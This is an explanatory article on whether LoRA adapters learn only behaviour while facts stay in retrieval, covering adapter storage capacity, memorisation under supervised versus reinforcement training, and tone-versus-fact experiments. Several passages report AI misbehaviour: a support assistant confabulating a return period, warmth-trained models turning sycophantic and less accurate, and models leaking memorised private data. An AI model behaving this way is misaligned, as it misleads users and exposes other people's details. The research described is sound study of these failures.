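# Whether low-rank adapters can hold behaviour while facts stay in retrieval

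## Adapters, dispositions and retrieval

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of changing how a large language model behaves. A developer trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the weights of the pretrained model (the base model) unchanged. Companies use adapters to give a general model a house tone, a fixed format, or a habit such as handing difficult cases to a person. Retrieval is another common way of fitting a model to a job. When a question comes in, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them.

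Many developers combine adapters with retrieval so that they can train behaviour and look up facts. The adapter is meant to hold how the model responds, while the documents hold what is true. This is practical because a shop that changes its returns policy can edit a document in a minute, whereas retraining takes longer and may have side effects. It is less clear that the division holds inside the weights, because an adapter learns from example text, and examples of how to behave nearly always contain facts too.

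### The low-rank update

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position. Both mainly multiply these lists by large matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset, adjusting all of these weights.

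Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping each matrix W frozen and learning only a correction to it. In the notation of Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, the adapted matrix is

W + (a/r)BA

where W has d_out rows and d_in columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. The developer chooses it, normally far below the dimensions of W, and also sets a, a fixed scale. An input x then takes two routes at once. W multiplies it as before. Alongside, A squeezes x down to r numbers and B expands those r numbers back to the full length of the output. The model multiplies this second result by a/r and adds it to the first. Only A and B change during training. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so that BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base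 model.

The matrix A has r × d_in entries and B has r × d_out, for a total of r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter on it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. Doubling the rank doubles the count, so A and B together would not have as many entries as W until rank 2,048. An adapter usually covers many matrices, so its full size is the sum over all of them.

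On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer at rank 4 and cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions need about 354 GB, against 35 TB for a hundred full copies. The developer can also add BA into W before deployment, so the adapter adds no delay in answering, and can subtract it later to swap in another adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the MLP layers for later work. Tan and colleagues, among others, have since adapted both.

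### Training the adapter

The formula does not specify what A and B should learn. That depends on the training method, and the three common methods expose the adapter to facts in different ways.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt and an example answer. It raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, by maximising the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt and y_t is the answer's token at position t. The sum does not distinguish how an answer is phrased from the facts it states. If the example answer apologises and then tells the customer they have 30 days, the tokens "sorry" and "30" count equally.

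Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer marks the better answer in each pair. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. OpenAI recommends it in *Model optimization* for getting the tone right in chat messages and the focus right in summaries. If the two answers state the same facts and differ only in manner, the facts should largely cancel out. If they also differ in a fact, the adapter can learn that fact along with the manner.

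In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. The developer has to supply a way of grading answers, but not a correct answer. Tan and colleagues point out that information about the right answer then reaches the adapter only through rewards for the model's own samples, and a string that the model never produces cannot be rewarded. The same limit applies to behaviour. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) argues that RL can reinforce only what the current model already samples with some probability. (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) If a model never hands a case to a person, the grader has no handover to reward, so the developer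 would have to show the model some examples first.

### Retrieval

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. OpenAI's *Question answering using embeddings-based search*, a tutorial for developers, describes a typical procedure. The developer splits the documents into short sections and runs each through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers such that related texts get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and software ranks the sections by how similar their lists are to the question's. The best matches go into the prompt with the question. In OpenAI's example, the prompt also includes an instruction to write "I don't know" if the answer is not in the text. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Answers are called open-book if the model had documents in its input and closed-book if it did not.

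OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* distinguishes two ways that answering from retrieved text can fail. The search may return the wrong text or bury the right text under irrelevant material, or the model may have the right text and misuse it. Training an adapter on the answering model can help with misuse, but it cannot supply a page that the search missed.

### The vocabulary, in one support case

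Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support assistant with an adapter, a store of policy documents, and two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. A customer writes that her desk arrived with a cracked top and asks how long she has to return it. The shop's policy allows 30 days.

A *disposition* is a stable tendency in how the model responds, whatever the topic. For example, the assistant may apologise once and answer in two plain sentences, then do the same when the next customer asks about an invoice. *Parametric knowledge* is the set of facts the model can state from its weights, without being given a document. The base model can probably state that EU law gives online buyers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase, because public text often repeats this. It can't state this shop's 30-day period unless the policy was in its training text or was added to the adapter.

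Now suppose the search returns nothing, and the assistant tells the customer in the same friendly tone that she has 60 days. This is *confabulation*, which means stating an invented or wrong fact as if it were known. *Memorised quotation* is a different fault, in which the assistant reproduces a passage word for word from training text. The passage may come from the adapter's training data, such as a paragraph of an old support chat with another customer's order number in it, or from the base model's, such as a clause from another shop's terms. A memorised passage can be accurate and still be private, out of date or about the wrong shop.

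The remaining terms describe what the assistant does when it should hold back. *Abstention* is declining to answer or admitting that it does not know the answer, for instance by telling the customer that it cannot find the return period for damaged goods. *Escalation* is passing her case to a person in the returns team, or telling her that it is still unresolved. *Tool restraint* is not calling a tool when the call is unnecessary, unhelpful or not permitted. The customer did not ask for a refund, so the assistant does not call the refund tool. If the policy document already answers her question, the assistant has no reason to look up her order either.

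Some dispositions involve facts. Suppose the shop wants a person to handle every damage claim above €200. Under the design rule, the habit of handing such claims to a person belongs in the adapter, but the €200 threshold is a fact about the shop that may change next year. If every training example uses that threshold, the adapter may well learn both. A careful developer would keep the threshold in a retrieved document and train the assistant to apply whatever threshold it finds there.

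### Where the rule comes from

The rule began as practical advice from companies that sell access to models. One of the plainest versions is in OpenAI's search tutorial, dated June 2022 and since revised and archived. OpenAI writes there that fine-tuning suits specialised tasks and styles but is "less reliable for factual recall". It supports this with an analogy, in which fine-tuning is like studying for an exam a week away and putting text into the prompt is like taking the exam with open notes. A user's copy of an earlier OpenAI fine-tuning guide, pasted into the forum thread *Frustrations with OpenAI's Documentation*, has the list that many developers remember: style, tone, format, and cases where it is easier to "show, not tell".

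OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* turns this into a method of diagnosis. It recommends improving the context when the model lacks information, and training the model when it has the information but behaves inconsistently. Its example is correcting errors in Icelandic sentences. GPT-4 with no examples scored 62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the score to 87. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model lowered the score by four points. The model already had the Icelandic it needed, so the extra context did not help. One task is weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI also tells developers that the two methods can be combined and that some uses will need both.

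Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) similarly recommends fine-tuning on the ground that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior". That is too strong if taken literally, since an instruction in a prompt can change a model's tone. Vendors do not always separate behaviour from facts so sharply. Microsoft elsewhere describes prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning as complementary, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* offers customers a model that more reliably produces their desired "style and content". OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

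*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the advice something closer to a theory, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It proposed that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, three-quarters from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Only thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious, with answers that refused in whole or in part. The trained model responded safely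 to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but did worse when the bad intent was only implied.

This is decent evidence that a model can learn a manner of answering from little data. It is much weaker evidence about facts, because a judge's preference can't show whether the model also learned some of the content of those 1,000 answers. Zhou and colleagues also don't mention an adapter in their account of the training. Later papers question the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the early experiments show only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that supporters had offered three different kinds of evidence: few training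 examples, few changed parameters, and prompting alone. The difference between the first two matters for LoRA, because an adapter changes few parameters by design but a developer can train it on any number of examples.

Mind Lab's 2026 paper applies the rule to adapters. It describes millions of personal models on one shared base. Each person's adapter would carry preferences, skills and tool habits, while raw facts, past episodes and documents would stay in retrieval or other external memory. Mind Lab reasons that a strong base model already has the competence, so the adapter only needs to steer it. It supports this with an RL comparison on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-8 adapter achieved 20.6% of its possible remaining improvement, compared with 8.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all its weights trained. Mind Lab concedes that the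 comparison changes both model size and training method, and mathematics also differs from tone or tool habits. The proposed split is not strict, since Mind Lab allows the adapter "some memory-like behavior".

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) makes the sharpest objection, calling the divide between customising a task and injecting knowledge "a distinction without a difference". Its example moves from one to the other in small steps: training a model to write in British English, then to write as if it were British, then to act as an athlete competing for England at the World Cup, then to act as if England had won. By the last step the model has learnt a "fact", and it is hard to say where style stopped. This is a persuasive argument against treating style and fact as two separate kinds of thing in the weights, even though the paper's own adapters learnt a tone far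 better than they learnt recent events. It is a weaker argument against the rule as engineering advice, because the furniture shop still knows which of its sentences it will have to edit when the policy changes.

### Three claims inside the rule

"Train behaviour, retrieve facts" combines three claims that could each be false independently, and most of the support described so far applies to only one of them.

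An adapter can carry a disposition. A developer can test this by comparing the adapted model with the base model on topics absent from the training data. If the assistant learnt its manner from chats about desks and keeps it when asked about invoices, the claim holds for that manner. LIMA and the vendors' guides mostly address this claim, though LIMA does not use an adapter.

An adapter can learn a disposition without learning facts, but it may still memorise some facts from its training examples. Vendors advise that fine-tuning is an unreliable way to teach facts, and people tend to misread this as meaning that it teaches none. An adapter could get most questions about the returns policy wrong and still repeat one customer's order number. Adapters have room to store such details, since Tan and colleagues measured LoRA adapters storing 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter when trained on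 random tokens. Researchers can test for memorisation by asking the model closed-book questions about facts that occur only in the adapter's training examples, and by giving it the opening words of those examples to see whether it continues them.

An adapter can damage the model's existing knowledge and honesty even if it has stored nothing new. Training on hundreds of confident replies might produce an assistant that answers "60 days" where the base model would have admitted that it did not know. OpenAI touches on this danger in its exam analogy, in which the student may "misremember facts it never read". To check for this damage, a developer has to ask the model the same questions with and without the adapter, and count how many correct answers were lost and how many admissions of ignorance became guesses.

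## How much an adapter can store

Measurements show that an adapter of ordinary size can store far more information than a typical set of support chats contains, even though a rank-16 adapter can have less than 1% as many weights as the matrices it corrects. Its small size therefore doesn't limit it to learning tone and prevent it from learning facts such as a customer list. How much of its capacity it uses depends mostly on the training method and on what the example answers contain.

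### Measuring storage with random text

It is hard to measure how much an adapter stores by training it on ordinary text. If training makes a model better at predicting a sentence about return periods, the adapter may have stored that sentence, or it may have learnt how support staff write. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or subject to learn, and knowing one doesn't help a model predict another, so a model can only get better at predicting a sequence by storing something about it.

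Tan and colleagues apply this method to adapters. Each of their sequences has 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Picking one item from 2,048 takes 11 yes-or-no answers, or 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The measurement then relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a standard compression method can write x in

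ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

bits, which is the codelength of x. Better predictions give shorter codes. A model that knows nothing about these sequences needs at least 704 bits on average, so the memorised bits are whatever the trained model saves below that figure:

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

If the adapted model can write a sequence in 204 bits, the adapter has stored 500 bits about it.

The measure tends to undercount what an adapter stores, because a model pretrained on real language assigns very low probabilities to random tokens. Before any adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, needs 1,068 bits to encode an average random sequence. An adapter has to remove the 364 bits caused by this mismatch before the measure counts any memorisation.

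Tan and colleagues measure an adapter's capacity by training it on datasets of several sizes, adding up the memorised bits in each set, and taking the largest total. One rank-16 adapter stored about 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences, the same from 4,096, and 653,000 from 8,192. The largest set contained four times as much information as the smallest, but the adapter stored only 5% more, so it was close to full. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that the adapters had never seen and found less than a quarter of a memorised bit per sequence.

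### Two to three bits per parameter

The most thorough measurements use a model with only 2.2 million parameters, which Tan and colleagues could afford to train for 256,000 steps.

| Trained weights | Rank | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (full fine-tuning) | n/a | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on attention and MLP layers | 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers only | 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
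| LoRA on attention and MLP layers | 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention and MLP layers | 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers only | 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The figure for full fine-tuning is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found for models trained from scratch at the same numerical precision, which is some evidence that the method carries over to fine-tuning. The rank-16 adapter stores 86% as much per parameter as the whole model.

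Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter. The smaller model's adapter, which had 550,000 parameters, held 98% of the information in 800 random sequences and 54% in 3,200. These runs were much shorter, and measured storage was still rising when they ended.

An adapter can hold arbitrary data unrelated to anything in the base model. Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a frozen network with random weights. At first it stored just 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random network's outputs were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on a pretrained model with the same addition. These were single runs, but the gap between 0.71 and 3.23 is large.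 Mind Lab justifies keeping facts elsewhere by treating an adapter purely as a way of steering competence that the base model already has. The results count against that view, though an adapter may well steer too.

Tan and colleagues estimate that an adapter of practical size could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Their example, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, has about 40 million parameters, which could store 2 bits each. A random eight-digit identifier in their experiments carries 26.4 bits, so the adapter would have room for about 3 million of them.

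This estimate extrapolates from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, with adapters trained only to memorise, and bits per parameter may change with the size or type of the base model. But the exact number matters little for the design rule, because the adapter would run out of room for 3,000 order numbers only if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

### Rank and placement

Raising the rank adds parameters, and in these experiments it also increased how much each parameter stored. On the small model, going from rank 1 to rank 16 raised storage from 2.39 to 3.40 bits per parameter, so total storage grew about 23 times, or roughly as r^1.13 for rank r. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that, in models with 8 billion parameters, recall improves with rank and drops once the facts exceed the adapter's capacity.

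The choice of layers matters too. Of the table's three adapters of almost equal size, the one on MLP layers stores 1.5 times as much as the one on attention layers. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and an attention adapter of about the same size stored 0.53. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP adapter directly changes the numbers from which the model predicts the next token, whereas an attention adapter acts through weighted averages over earlier positions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the attention adapters on Qwen were sensitive to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). At a rate three times higher, the attention adapter stored nothing measurable.

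Adapting only the attention layers leaves less room for facts, but it also makes the adapter worse at learning what the developer wants. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman compared placements on Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-256 adapter on attention layers learnt less than a rank-128 adapter on MLP layers, although both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. Adding attention layers to an MLP adapter didn't help further. The MLP layers, which developers adapt for better results, also have the most storage. Even at 0.53 bits per parameter, an attention adapter with millions of parameters could still hold many order numbers.

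### From stored bits to a correct answer

A capacity in bits does not tell a developer whether the model will recite a given phone number. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied the connection on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured loss, the training penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, and found that an adapter of rank r memorising a text of ℓ tokens reduces the average loss by

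ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

where C, α, β and b are constants fitted to each model and type of text, the first three of them positive. They call this the parametric memory law. More rank lowers the loss further, and a longer text makes each token harder to store. The curve fits their measurements closely, whether the text is natural or random.

Xu and colleagues found many settings in which the average loss was nearly zero but the model reproduced almost none of the text. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. A correct token with a probability above 0.5 is therefore always chosen, but one below 0.5 may lose to another token. One wrong token changes the context for every token after it, so errors at a few positions can stop the model from reproducing a passage that the adapter has otherwise stored. In one set of runs on random text, a single position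 accounted for 28% of the failures.

The team also trained adapters on lists of names and phone numbers, adapting only the MLP block of one layer. On Qwen3-8B, with lists of roughly 100 to 3,200 entries, the model gave the exact number for 2% of names at rank 1, 56% at rank 8 and 99.5% at rank 32. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary supervised training at rank 32 achieved 47%. A modified version that focused on tokens still below the threshold achieved 96% with an adapter of the same size, so rank was not what limited the ordinary method.

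### Why LoRA seemed to learn less

Some respectable evidence supports the belief that adapters hold little. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, once with LoRA and once with all the weights trainable. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the model with a rank-256 adapter solved 22% of the problems in a programming test, and the fully trained model solved 26%. The fully trained model had nearly matched the adapter's 22% after 4 billion tokens.

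On a smaller set of programming questions and answers, about 73 million tokens, adapters scored 36% at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning. The adapters also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After this training, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.41 on tests of general reasoning, compared with 0.51 for the rank-64 adapter.

Capacity accounts for much of this, because LoRA learns less when the data exceeds what the adapter can store. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model needs at most around one bit per token to memorise typical training text. On that estimate, the Python code held up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has some 640 million parameters and can store about 1.3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, so the code was perhaps fifteen times too big for it. In Schulman's experiments,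 adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, and low-rank adapters fell behind only after a number of steps that depended on their rank. A company that trains an assistant on a few thousand chats is nowhere near exceeding an adapter's capacity.

### What supervised training stores and rewards do not

Capacity is the most an adapter can hold, and ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of it. Tan and colleagues measured how much is used by training the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, once with SFT and once with GRPO. Both runs made three passes through the same 2,000 prompts. GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt and gave each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

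The first task was three-digit addition, which the base model already got right 77% of the time. SFT and GRPO both raised this to about 95%. To separate learning to add from storing particular sums, the researchers measured how much more each adapter shortened the codelength of its training answers than that of unseen answers. They then subtracted the corresponding gap for control adapters trained on other sums. This left about 193 bits specific to the training examples for SFT and 57 for GRPO.

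Both numbers are tiny. The adapter has 2.2 million parameters, so it can probably store several million bits, and 193 bits over 2,000 examples is less than a tenth of a bit per example. Supervised training stores little information in the adapter when the model can already predict most of each answer.

The situation is very different when the model can't work out the answer. In the second task, each prompt contained a fictitious personnel record and a question about it, so the model only had to read the answer from the record. Among these prompts, the researchers planted questions about secrets, such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared nowhere in the input. Some answers were two-digit codes containing 6.6 bits of information, and others were eight-digit identifiers containing 26.4 bits.

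SFT stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit codes and 60% of those of the identifiers. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the training set, far too few for the model to recite it. It stored 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times, which would give the model roughly a one-in-six chance of producing the full number in a single try. GRPO stored no bits of any secret, though the model trained with it answered the ordinary record questions perfectly.

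GRPO can reward only what the model samples, and the model never sampled a correct eight-digit identifier. When all eight guesses in a group score zero, none beats the group average, so the rewards produce no gradient for the adapter. The model can guess a two-digit code by luck, but when a code appeared 64 times in the training set, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses at it were right. The average codelength fell slightly, from 9.1 bits to 8.9, and stayed above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess.

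Schulman makes the same argument by counting bits. One reward at the end of an answer supplies about one bit, however long the answer is. His mathematics training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in his RL experiments. In the addition experiments, however, GRPO stored 57 bits about its training sums, because the model often sampled the right answer and the reward then reinforced that whole answer. Rewards can't teach facts that the model would never guess, such as order numbers and most private details, but they can reinforce a fact that it already tends to produce.

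Other work also suggests that models memorise little of their RL data. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted random token strings in documents used for RL fine-tuning, then tried to detect them from the trained model's probabilities. It reports a detection score of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), describes earlier work that found minimal evidence of memorised RL data, but also found that text memorised during supervised fine-tuning usually survives later RL. So if a developer uses supervised examples before RL to introduce a habit such as handing over cases, any secrets in those examples are likely to stay in the model. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), RL that rewarded only correct answers to harmless questions even made it easier to extract private data the model had memorised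 earlier.

Developers who use SFT can also limit storage by putting the fact in the prompt. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that ended in a four-digit code. When the code was in both the input and the example answer, the model learnt to copy it and could not recall it once it was removed from the input, even after many repetitions in training. When the code was only in the example answer, the model had to predict it, and could memorise it strongly after a few repetitions. The experiments cover supervised fine-tuning in general rather than adapters, but they suggest that a simple precaution for the furniture shop would be to include the returns policy in the prompt of every training example that mentions the 30 days.

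The same study gives a reason not to assume that any fixed number of repetitions is safe. Codes that appeared twice left no detectable trace when every planted code appeared twice, but became detectable when the training set also contained codes repeated up to 64 times. Codes placed late in training also left stronger traces than their number of repetitions would suggest.

### What a choice of rank guarantees

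Rank roughly limits how much an adapter can store, but for most behavioural training the limit is too high to matter. Suppose the furniture shop trains on 2,000 chats, each with 200 tokens of answers. At one bit per token, that is 400,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold this 200 times over. Dropping to rank 1 doesn't lower the limit enough, since the remaining 3 million parameters could still hold it 15 times over.

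A low rank also doesn't force an adapter to learn a general rule instead of memorizing its examples. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on 500 worked examples of the formula 3x + 5y + 7. With ordinary supervised training at rank 2, the model got every tested training example right but only 38% of new ones. Reducing the rank to 1 lowered those scores to 83% on training examples and 19% on new ones.

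A higher rank doesn't guarantee better recall. *Route to Remember* (2026) used adapters as memory for facts about users and found accuracy almost flat between rank 16 and rank 64. Rank 128 did worse and gave the most invented answers, which the paper attributes to mild overfitting. It concludes that training data and the training objective matter more than adapter size in this range.

An adapter would have to be far smaller than LoRA normally allows for its size alone to keep facts out. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built such adapters by sharing a handful of trained numbers across the whole model. With 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems. SFT with the same number of parameters reached 83%. The team thinks SFT did worse because a supervised example does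 not show which of its details matter, so the model has to absorb all of them, whereas a reward singles out what improved the answer.

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, too few to store eight of the random identifiers. A developer can therefore be sure that an adapter of that size won't store a customer list, whatever the training data contain. But mathematics suits the method unusually well, because a program can check the answers and the base model already solves most of the problems and may have seen similar ones in pretraining. The result does not show that a house tone or a habit of escalation would fit in 26 bytes.

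## Tone and manner

Tone is the clearest case for the design rule. An adapter can learn a strong tone from a few hundred example answers and keep it on new questions, while an adapter trained the same way on encyclopedia articles learns few of the facts in them. But the likely reasons for this gap support the rule less than the gap alone suggests. Training for tone can also affect accuracy. In several experiments, models trained to sound warm gave more wrong answers, even though researchers had tried to keep the facts in the training answers unchanged.

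### Ten tones and 259 articles

Zhao and colleagues compared how LoRA adapters on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro handle tone and facts. For tone, they took 1,500 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot about food, films and other small talk, and rewrote the chatbot's lines in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. They trained each adapter on 500 to 700 exchanges in a single tone. They then gave the ten adapted models the same new prompt and asked another Gemini model to match the ten answers to the ten tones. It matched 96.3% of the answers correctly and got all ten right 94.7% of the time.

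For facts, they trained the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, which was after its original training data ended. Training made 40 passes through the data, as it had for the tone adapters. The test questions asked for details from the articles, such as the heat index recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April 2024. The adapted models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

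The tone test was fairly easy, because most readers could tell a sarcastic chatbot from a melancholic one at a glance and the test prompts came from the same pool of small talk as the training examples. The score might be lower for a subtler house style, or for a prompt such as a complaint about an invoice. Still, the gap between 96% and 11% is far too large for an easy test to explain.

### Why the facts were harder

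Zhao and colleagues don't take these two numbers as proof of the rule, because the experiments differed in several ways at once. Each tone adapter had to learn one thing, which they estimate at about 5 bits of information, while the article adapters had to learn hundreds of facts, many of them dates and statistics. The tone adapters also trained on chats and then answered chat prompts, while the article adapters trained on long articles and then answered exam questions.

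To separate these differences, the team ran nearly 4,000 experiments, putting about 700 adapted models through six kinds of test. They varied the number of facts (20, 200 or 4,000) and their type (numbers, categories or emotions). The facts concerned real things, fictional things, or a persona for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger. The training text took the form of articles, questions and answers, role-play or worked reasoning. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text in every format. The team kept only test questions that a model could answer five times out of five with the information in its prompt.

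Models that trained on question-and-answer pairs recalled facts much better than models that trained on articles. They also did better at filling in a missing sentence in an article, even though that task most resembles article training. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Models usually gave a number of about the right size but the wrong value, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text rose too. Models that could state a fact when asked directly often failed to use it in longer reasoning.

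The experiments found no significant difference between how easily a model learned facts about the persona it plays and facts about a footballer or a comb jelly. If learning a manner were different in kind from learning about the world, the persona facts should have been easier. This comparison is narrower than the others, because persona training only made sense as role-play, but it is the paper's main reason for rejecting the divide between style and facts. According to the paper, tone is easy to learn because it is a small amount of non-numerical information, every training answer repeats it, and the test has the same format as the training. A fact with all of these advantages should also be easy to learn.

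The rule is still good advice for a company that was planning to train a model on its manuals. It is less reassuring for a company that trains on support chats, which are questions and answers that repeat a few dozen policies many times. Those conditions are close to the best in the study for teaching facts. If hundreds of the furniture shop's chats say that it doesn't deliver to islands, the adapter will probably learn this, whether or not the shop wants it to. It may learn the 30-day return period more slowly, because that is a number.

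The models are old (Gemini 1.5's training data ended in November 2023), and newer ones may well learn more than 11% of the facts in a set of articles. The same patterns appeared in the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is some reason to expect that training on questions and answers would still work better than training on articles with a newer model.

### The claim that LoRA learns only style

An earlier result seems to support the rule more strongly. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) concluded that LoRA mostly teaches a model how to begin its answers and which stylistic words to use. They trained Llama 2 and other open models on general instruction-and-answer datasets, using either rank-8 adapters or full fine-tuning.

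They then compared each tuned model with its base model. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token. If the base model ranked it first, tuning had made no difference at that point. With LoRA, the two models mostly agreed. The differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence and were largely words such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning changed tokens of all kinds throughout.

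Increasing the training data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not significantly raise the adapters' scores, including those for factual accuracy. Experts also tried to trace false phrases in the models' answers back to the training data. They linked 87% of the false phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, but only 13.9% of those from LoRA models.

This is good evidence of what LoRA learnt from those datasets, but it doesn't show the limit of what LoRA can learn. General instruction data mostly covers what the base model already knows. Tan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained adapters that stored random tokens and phone numbers, which no base model could have predicted. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fine-tuning for a specific domain or task. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, and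 LoRA usually needs a higher one, so their adapters may have learnt less than they could have.

A shop's support chats are domain data, so an adapter trained on them would have much more to learn than how to begin a sentence.

Even an adapter that changed only how answers begin could affect the facts they state, because each token depends on those before it. For example, an answer that begins "You're absolutely right" is more likely to go on to agree than one that begins "Not quite".

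### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether tone can change correctness, published in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy means affirming what a user believes, true or not. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. To check the rewrites, they compared 50 of them with the originals.

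They trained five models on these replies for two passes. Four were open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with rank-8 adapters. The fifth was GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service. They describe that service as full fine-tuning, so the GPT-4o result is not about LoRA.

They then tested the models on trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and medical questions (MedQA). The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. These averages for plain questions are smaller than the 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract and repeated in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review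 of chatbot habits.

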